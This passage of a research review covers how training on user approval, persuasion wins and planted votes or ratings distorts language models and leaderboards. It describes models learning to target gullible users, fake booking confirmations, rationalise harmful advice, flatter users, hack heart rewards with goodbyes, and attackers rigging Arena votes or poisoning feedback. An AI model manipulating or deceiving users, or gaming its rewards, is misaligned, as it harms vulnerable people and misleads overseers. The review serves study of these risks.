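The word "gullible" in a background note might seem to make the task too easy. To check, Williams and colleagues ran further tests in which half the users were gameable:

- *Favourite colour.* Notes for gameable users mentioned red things and notes for the others mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes described character. The researchers suggest that a model with safety training may be more careful with someone described as gullible.
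- *Opening message only.* Without any notes, the model could still use clear differences in how users described their problem. When the differences were subtle, it struggled until it had seen a second message.
- *Identical openings.* The model could tell users apart only by how they responded during the conversation.

In the two hardest versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users were harmful. Poor information made the model less precise in targeting gameable users, so it also harmed some people who would not have rewarded harmful behavior.

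The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied, which offers some clues about whether approval had become its goal. Occasionally the model wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses. Far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. When told that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, it concluded that the doctors were wrong. The model's training had not included or rewarded written reasoning.

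This pattern fits better with the claim that training selects whatever wins approval than with the claim that the model deliberately pursues approval. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, so it can't settle which claim is right. Developers who check a model's reasoning for manipulation could find a sincere-sounding justification harder to spot than an open admission.

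### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The quiz test measures how far a user's stated opinion moves a model's accuracy. The feedback test measures how much a model's comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution depend on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity figure is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to finish a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse in every column.

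| Model | Sycophancy: quiz | Sycophancy: feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

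The model that targeted 2% of users and the one that lied about bookings both scored about the same as the original. The model that gave dangerous advice looked slightly better than before.

One reason is that the test prompts lack the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour, such as a note about a dependent user who wants permission to gamble. The tests also cover different conduct, since a false booking confirmation is neither toxic nor a change of opinion on a quiz. The models' bad behaviour did spread to some new situations, so the low scores do not simply mean that the training had no effect outside its own setting.

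A reader of the researchers' post asked whether the tests would work if the prompts included a gameable user's background. The researchers guessed that scores would be much worse, and thought that running such tests regularly on every user's stored memory would be affordable. They expected this to catch only some of the harm, because their attempts to filter harmful conversations had similar limits. An outside tester would also have trouble finding the right cues without access to the training conversations.

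### Added safety data and vetoes

The researchers tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while removing the harm. First, they mixed public examples of safe and unsafe replies into every round of training. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings. The safety data did bring the therapy model's test scores well below the original model's (see table), so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

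The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, inspect the highly rated conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they also trained the model against the vetoed conversations. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of two of the better ones did not add together when combined.

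In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of therapy training it was rejecting almost all of them. The model still learned extreme behaviour from the milder conversations that remained. If slightly indulgent replies consistently earn higher ratings than slightly firmer ones, training makes the model more indulgent, and it can go further than any example it saw. Cleaning such data may therefore require correcting the trend among harmless replies as well as deleting harmful ones.

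In booking and advice on actions, the judge missed much of the problem, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Training with the veto stopped the model from claiming false bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Travellers will eventually discover a false confirmation, but someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking system was down.

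In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole because each detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive for the next. The booking results support this comparison. In therapy talk, however, the vetoes reduced the harm somewhat but did not obviously change its form.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and risky actions always turn out to be enjoyable. In the main text of the 2024 version, they also describe the advice setting as unrealistic.

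They reply that the results need only a small minority of real users to resemble the simulated ones. Some people reward validation, judge advice before they know its consequences, or rate actions they can't see. Others may deliberately reward harmful replies. This is a good answer to the objection that most users are sensible, but the simulated gameable users rewarded validation every time, and every conversation received a finely graded score. Real feedback, such as the heart reactions in Han and colleagues' data, is much sparser and noisier. A consistent 2% of simulated users may therefore provide a stronger signal than a larger share of real ones.

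Testing real users would require releasing increasingly manipulative models to them, which the researchers considered costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, and argue that its results probably understate the danger. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. User feedback is therefore easier to game in principle than feedback from paid raters. But the study does not show that a model trained on real feedback would learn to pick out vulnerable individuals.

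Another limitation is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, and much stronger ones are in everyday use by late 2026. Harmful behaviour also increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to find manipulative strategies more easily, though their own training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. A commercial developer would also have stronger safety training and better judges than GPT-4o-mini, and the experiments don't show which of these advances would matter more.

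Most of the harm figures depend on an AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, which also served as the veto and played the user in the advice setting, so its blind spots could affect several stages. In the versions without background notes, the grader often failed to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful, and the researchers estimate that the measured rate could not have exceeded about 90%. The simulated ratings and the share of users who took a risky action do not depend on the grader. These results show that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation, but estimating how often it does so in products requires evidence from products, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

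### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

Companies might also train models to win kinds of approval other than a user's thumbs-up. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, two open models with 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each read two messages and chose one.

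The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description or news article behind them, so an invented detail could make a message more appealing without penalty, much like a false booking confirmation.

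The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points. The harm rates are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task | Model | Gain | Harm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
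| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased with both training methods.

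The paper's summary reports these increases in relative terms, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from different runs. Llama achieved the 6.3% gain with the simpler method, which raised deception by 5.7%. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%.

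Some of the changes are too small to be sure of. El and Zou tested each task on 1,024 items. If each model wrote one message per item, Llama's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches, which chance could easily produce. Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou averaged several runs of the grader, which reduces the grader's inconsistency but not the chance variation between items.

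In sales, the size of the gain also did not reliably predict the size of the harm. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% although its win rate hardly changed. Deception may therefore have been a by-product of imitating more emphatic pitches rather than what won customers over.

To address doubts about their simulated audience, El and Zou reran the experiments with an audience described by demographic profiles instead of personalities. They also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), very close to the result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that persuasion learned from simulated customers can work on real ones. The test did not separate the false claims from the rest of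 the text, so we don't know whether they helped.

### How a model's own answers shape its training data

Even raters who judge answers well can teach a model something they dislike, because the model supplies the answers they compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that tended to use the word "AI" in its good answers and leave it out of its poor ones.

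Suppose a reward model scores answers on their quality and on whether they contain the word "AI". If every good answer the raters compared contains the word and every poor one lacks it, how well the model fits their choices depends only on the total weight of the two features. Putting all the weight on quality therefore fits exactly as well as putting 70% on quality and 30% on the word, but with the second split, adding "AI" to any answer raises its score. The comparisons can't rule out that split because they record which answer won but not why.

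The researchers deliberately built this link between quality and bias into Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model to show the pattern mainly when a prompt contained the ordinary phrase "can you". The model then gave four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt to create the preference data.

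In 41.2% of the pairs GPT-4.1 ranked, only the winning answer contained the word "AI", while in 0.1% only the losing answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. Raters can produce this imbalance without liking the word. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time.

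Training against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Best-of-N sampling with 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. It also amplified nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

The effect did not require the secret phrase. In a version without it, Hahm and colleagues found that 45% of answers contained the word before any selection, 65% when they chose the best of two answers, 82% with the best of four, and 97% with the best of 16. If every answer containing the word had beaten every answer without it, the best of two would have contained it 70% of the time and the best of four 91%. The share still rose from 11% to 33% when they made biased answers only slightly better than the rest, but it did not rise when they removed the difference in quality.

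Replacing the reward model doesn't necessarily help. Four independent reward models that penalized the word still selected answers containing it, because those answers were better in other respects. The biased data can also affect models without the built-in link. Training with reward models fitted to that data raised the word's frequency from 10% to 21% in one ordinary model and from 11% to 15% in another.

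Such a learning process is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, even if the model has no plan to influence anyone. Alignment tampering also differs from reward tampering because it can happen without changing the raters or records.

Most attempts to remove the bias also sacrificed quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the word to 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the word appeared in every answer, and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the updated model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly. A method for detecting the problem from the model's internal activity had a false positive rate of 56%.

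These results depend on the link the researchers put in. They leave open whether ordinary training creates links strong enough to matter, but cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also showed a political bias. An attacker could also create such a link on purpose. When Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, pairs making up 5% of the data amplified the bias about as much as the original tampered dataset did.

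## Simulated attacks by people who plant votes and ratings

A much smaller share of false data than the 5% in Hahm and colleagues' test can change the order of the models on a public leaderboard. Researchers have estimated the share needed by adding votes to copies of real voting records. Others have trained models on false feedback to see whether a few users could change a chatbot's answers for everyone. They all worked offline, so none of their votes reached a live ranking.

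### How Arena turns votes into scores

Most of the leaderboard studies use data from Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. It opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), visitors had cast more than 3 million votes on over 400 models by May 2025. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for the text leaderboard alone at over 5 million.

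*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of Arena's voters, describes how voting works on the site. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site, not the visitor, chooses which two models to show.

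Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. It then converts the scores to the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64% and a lead of 10 points means about 51%. Two models a few points apart are almost evenly matched, but a list sorted by score still puts one above the other.

A high rank gives a model's developer good publicity, and outsiders can profit from it too. Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31* lists a betting contract that paid out according to which company had the top Arena score at the end of 2025. Traders traded about $447,000 on it.

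### How many false votes it takes

Arena hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found this protection weak. A simple classifier could tell from an answer's wording whether a particular model had written it, with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested.

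They then simulated attackers on a copy of Arena with about 1.7 million past votes. The attackers voted for or against a target model whenever they thought it had appeared, and otherwise moved on without voting. The table gives some of the results.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes it already had | False votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
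| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that altering the leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes, though moving the target model by a single place sometimes takes three times as many. The attackers needed far more prompts than votes because a random pair of models rarely includes the target.

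The leaderboard's size makes it look more secure than it is. The 696 votes that moved a model into first place were 0.04% of all votes, but they equalled 3.5% of the votes that model already had. Models with few votes are easier to move, as the last row shows.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, but let the attackers vote in every contest. Casting 20,000 new votes this way raised the target models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when attackers voted only in contests that included the target.

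Min and colleagues write that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank. In their main tests, models needed about 2,000 votes on average for each place gained, so the lower figure probably applies to models whose scores are very close to their neighbours'. They also count every contest an attacker enters as a vote, so their 20,000 votes should be compared with the 45,000 prompts in the table, not the 696 votes. Their target models also started much lower, at about 92nd place on average.

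### Why votes in other contests count

In Min and colleagues' tests, attackers who voted in every contest raised their target five or six places even when it appeared in none of them. This is possible because Bradley–Terry scores are relative. Suppose A has won 60 of its 100 contests against C, B has won 62 of its 100 against C, and A and B have never met. B ranks first. If an attacker adds four votes for C against B, B's record falls to 62 wins in 104 contests, or 59.6%, and A moves into first place.

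All models on Arena are linked through shared opponents, so a vote in one contest slightly shifts many scores. An attacker can choose whichever verdict most helps the target. The two raters in the earlier five-person example did this when they lied about C to lift B above A.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated planting votes in a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. By adding up to 10,000 votes, they raised models by as many as 20 places, and many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000.

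The researchers also changed models' rankings without any false votes. Reka Core, which ranked 33rd, did well in Hungarian, and it rose to 18th when they added copies of real Hungarian contests with their real results. For some models, 500 extra contests in a favourable language were enough to change the ranking. Checking votes for honesty would not help, because each vote could be sincere and the distortion comes from the choice of questions.

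Someone who can submit models to a leaderboard can also improve a target model's position relative to its rivals by adding copies of a model that the target usually beats but the rivals usually lose to. Ten copies typically raised the target by one to seven places, and at most by 15. Combining copies with favourable prompts raised one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten.

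### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be easy to change even if nobody is trying to. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of existing votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

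Removing two votes (about 0.003%) from a set of 57,477 Arena votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, the same version had lost, once to the model ranked 43rd and once to the model ranked 45th. The table compares this result with other rankings.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
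| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

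These figures show how fragile the rankings are, but they aren't evidence of fraud. The two votes may have been sincere or accidental. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder, in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but the problem matters even without an attacker. If two votes in 57,477 can reverse a lead, the lead is much smaller than the variation you would expect from asking a different group of visitors, and the two models are best described as tied.

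Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested other small changes to the same 57,477 votes. Reversing three votes changed the top model, as did adding nine. They also found that removing five votes would change it, but Huang, Shen and colleagues had already found a way to do so by removing two. Such figures are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of votes an attacker would have to change.

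An attacker has to choose the votes carefully. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. Overturning a ranking took about 13 times as many changes, on average across their datasets, when the new leader's advantage had to exceed the margin of error. Even under that requirement, reversing only a dozen votes could be enough at one point in Arena's ranking.

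The result for nine added votes most closely resembles fraud, but it assumes that the attacker can choose which models are compared. The dataset's 64 models make 2,016 possible pairs. If the site drew all pairs equally often, an attacker would need about 2,000 prompts on average to see a particular pair once.

Careless voting falls between honest noise and fraud, so a site that removed every attacker would still have careless votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that models can move by up to five places in the rankings if 10% of votes come from careless or hostile voters.

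### False feedback that trains the model

False ratings in training data can change the model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Many earlier attacks on preference data assumed an attacker who could write both the prompts and the answers. A chatbot's user can't write its replies, but can prompt it so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then reward it when it does.

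The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them the attacker's. They mainly used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Williams and colleagues had used to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

One false claim was about an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose it in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. For false financial news, such as a sharp fall in the US stock market, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model scored about the same as before on a short test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the change.

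The attack also made the model write insecure code that didn't check whether a website was genuine. When choosing between a secure and an insecure version, the model picked the insecure one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But when it wrote its own code for open-ended tasks, 60% of its answers contained the flaw.

False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them false, the model still gave the answers it had originally learned when asked about a wag or the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. When the researchers instead wrote false examples directly into the training data, 10% of a 2,000-item dataset was enough to produce the false answer in 93% of open-ended replies. Denying users control over the text protected the model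 considerably against false facts, but not against bad coding habits.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains directly on pairs of answers. The model then gave the false answer in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. They call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below the earlier 65%. The difference suggests that the danger depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

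The model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when 100 false examples were diluted among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, much as Williams and colleagues argued about gameable users. They suggest that false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other things and don't counteract them.

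They didn't test shares of false ratings nearly as low as a large company might see. A hundred false ratings in a dataset of a million would be one in 10,000. But at the rate Han and colleagues reported for hearts, a hundred false reactions would equal the number of hearts from 100,000 ordinary messages.

### What the defences changed

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences, and judged them by how much they raised the cost of an attack. In a system with no defences, the main expense was building the classifier, at about $440. Three measures would add to this:

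- *Logins* make each extra account cost something, because attackers need an email address, phone number or social media profile for it.
- *Rate limits* force attackers to use more accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts a day, for example, 45,000 prompts would take one account 450 days.
- *Rejecting repeated prompts* forces attackers to prepare a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. For 45,000 prompts, that comes to about $99,000.

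When the paper appeared, Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and a filter for answers that reveal a model's name, and it was adding logins and another bot check. A developer who wanted to promote its own model could get around some of these defences, because it can recognise its model's answers from its records or from a hidden watermark.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues screened for unusual voters. They could detect attackers who voted at random in contests without the target, but not those who followed the published ranking. The site could also publish slightly altered scores and look for voters who followed the alterations. This improved detection, but larger alterations made the public ranking less accurate.

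Min and colleagues found a similar pattern. Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test also detected one of the stronger attacks, but when the attackers made about a fifth of their votes look normal, the detection rate dropped to 20% and they lost less than 15% of their gain.

Discarding individual votes that contradicted past results reduced gains moderately, from nearly ten places to six or seven under the strictest filter. Such a filter can also discard honest votes. It might well have removed the two surprising defeats in Huang, Shen and colleagues' data, making first place look more secure by assuming that the existing ranking was right. It would also make it harder for a weak model that had really improved to rise in the ranking.

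None of these checks stops people from choosing favourable questions, so Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by type and giving each group equal weight. To counter copied models, they tested a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by strong models. Under this rule, the largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

### From offline copies to live systems

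Several features of these simulations probably exaggerate the risk. Min and colleagues' 20,000-vote tests and Fleisig and colleagues' main results assume that attackers always know which models they are judging. When Min and colleagues hid the models' names in half the contests, the strongest attacks gained four to six places instead of about ten. The simulated sites also didn't investigate suspicious results or remove votes afterwards, as a real operator could.

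Larger datasets are also harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard has about 50 times as many votes as their sample, so a gain that took 2,000 false votes in the sample might take around 100,000 on the live site. Arena's coding and search leaderboards are much closer to the sample in size, so they would be easier to manipulate.

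The simulations could also understate the threat in other ways. Sites often show new models more frequently, which gives attackers more chances to vote on a model that has few votes. An attacker with enough money could also hire real people, who would pass any bot check. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop such an attacker completely. In Min and colleagues' tests, 100,000 honest votes cast during the attack reduced the attackers' gain by only about one place in the ranking.

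It is unclear whether anyone has tried this on Arena. In January 2025, its operators said they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that no one has tried, because screening missed the most skilled attackers in the simulations.

The training experiments are further from practice than the voting experiments. Hillel and colleagues used two old open models with 7 billion parameters and a handful of false claims. Commercial developers may filter feedback or combine it with other training data in ways that weaken the attack. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies seldom publish how much weight they give a user's thumbs-up.

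## Chatbots trained on the reactions of real users

OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they used people's reactions to train chatbots that have millions of users. OpenAI gave its account after withdrawing an update that flattered people, and Meta has published studies of a general assistant and of role-playing characters. Both companies had reasons to present their own work well, but their accounts include several failures.

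### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

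OpenAI builds each update from many small changes, which it tests separately and then combines. This update changed the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

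An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a predictor of thumbs-ups scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If developers add the predictor's score with weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* is more than a third. With *w* at 0.2, the honest reply still leads by 0.08. A second change that favours the flattering reply by 0.1 would also leave the honest one ahead if made alone, but the two changes together put the flattering reply ahead. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

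Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, checked it for safety problems, had experts try it by hand, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

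*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

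A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests.

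Users' approval therefore supplied part of HH's reward, helped HH beat the other candidates, and led the company to release it. The A/B test was not an independent check on the thumbs-up reward, because both measured much the same preference.

How much the new reward contributed remains unproven. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its post-mortem gives neither the weights of the rewards nor any result from retraining the model without the new one. In the newspaper's firmer account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams investigating HH "discovered the culprit", which was that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

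Some evidence also suggests that the reward added in April was not the only cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. These included GG, the version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, before the reward was added. However, thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to GG's sycophancy too, because OpenAI describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models. To isolate their effect, a company would have to train the same model with and without a reward for users' reactions, as Meta has done.

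### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot based on Llama 3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They differed only in the weight on a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would tap a heart. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

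| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users reacted to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% gain is much less certain. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the true margin is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

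The researchers report a 4% loss of helpfulness at the lower weight and a 16% loss at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because helpfulness here is a Bradley–Terry score, which has no fixed zero. A difference of 0.25 implies that the helpfulness model gives a typical reply from the version without the heart reward about a 56% chance of being preferred, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

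Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who tapped them were more likely to be active in their second week. Thumbs-ups were more weakly correlated with returning, and thumbs-downs were negatively correlated with it. These correlations don't show that a chatbot trained to collect more hearts will keep more users, because someone who enjoys a chatbot will tend both to tap hearts and to come back.

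The heart predictor's scores had correlated at 0.95 with live reactions to earlier versions. After the researchers trained against it, the predictor remained a fair guide but overestimated the gains. Its average score rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

The extra goodbyes came from users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. Each of the predictor's training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the reply, and whether the user had tapped a heart. The predictor could learn that farewells attract hearts, but a single label didn't show whether the user was rewarding the farewell or the pleasant conversation before it.

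During training, the reward scored each reply on its own, so a farewell could score highest among the candidate replies even if the user had more to say. The researchers also used separate sets of prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so the helpfulness reward did not penalize needless goodbyes on the prompts for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score.

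Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. The researchers report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. But the share of replies containing "bye" also nearly tripled at the lower weight, where the habit was not yet obvious to someone reading the conversations.

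The goodbyes explain very little of the gain in hearts. If each extra "bye" message was twice as likely to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Filtering out the goodbyes would therefore leave nearly all of the heart reward's effect in place. It is harder to judge whether the warmer tone was good for users, and hearts don't measure this. Han and colleagues found that the predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

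### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team decided not to train directly on such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the team improved the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made fifteen versions of the underlying model and ran a seven-day A/B test of each of the eight made after the public launch in July 2024.

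Their stated goal was engagement, which they measured in two ways. *Breadth* is how regularly the average user engages during the test. *Depth* is how much people engage, counting only those who engage at all. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

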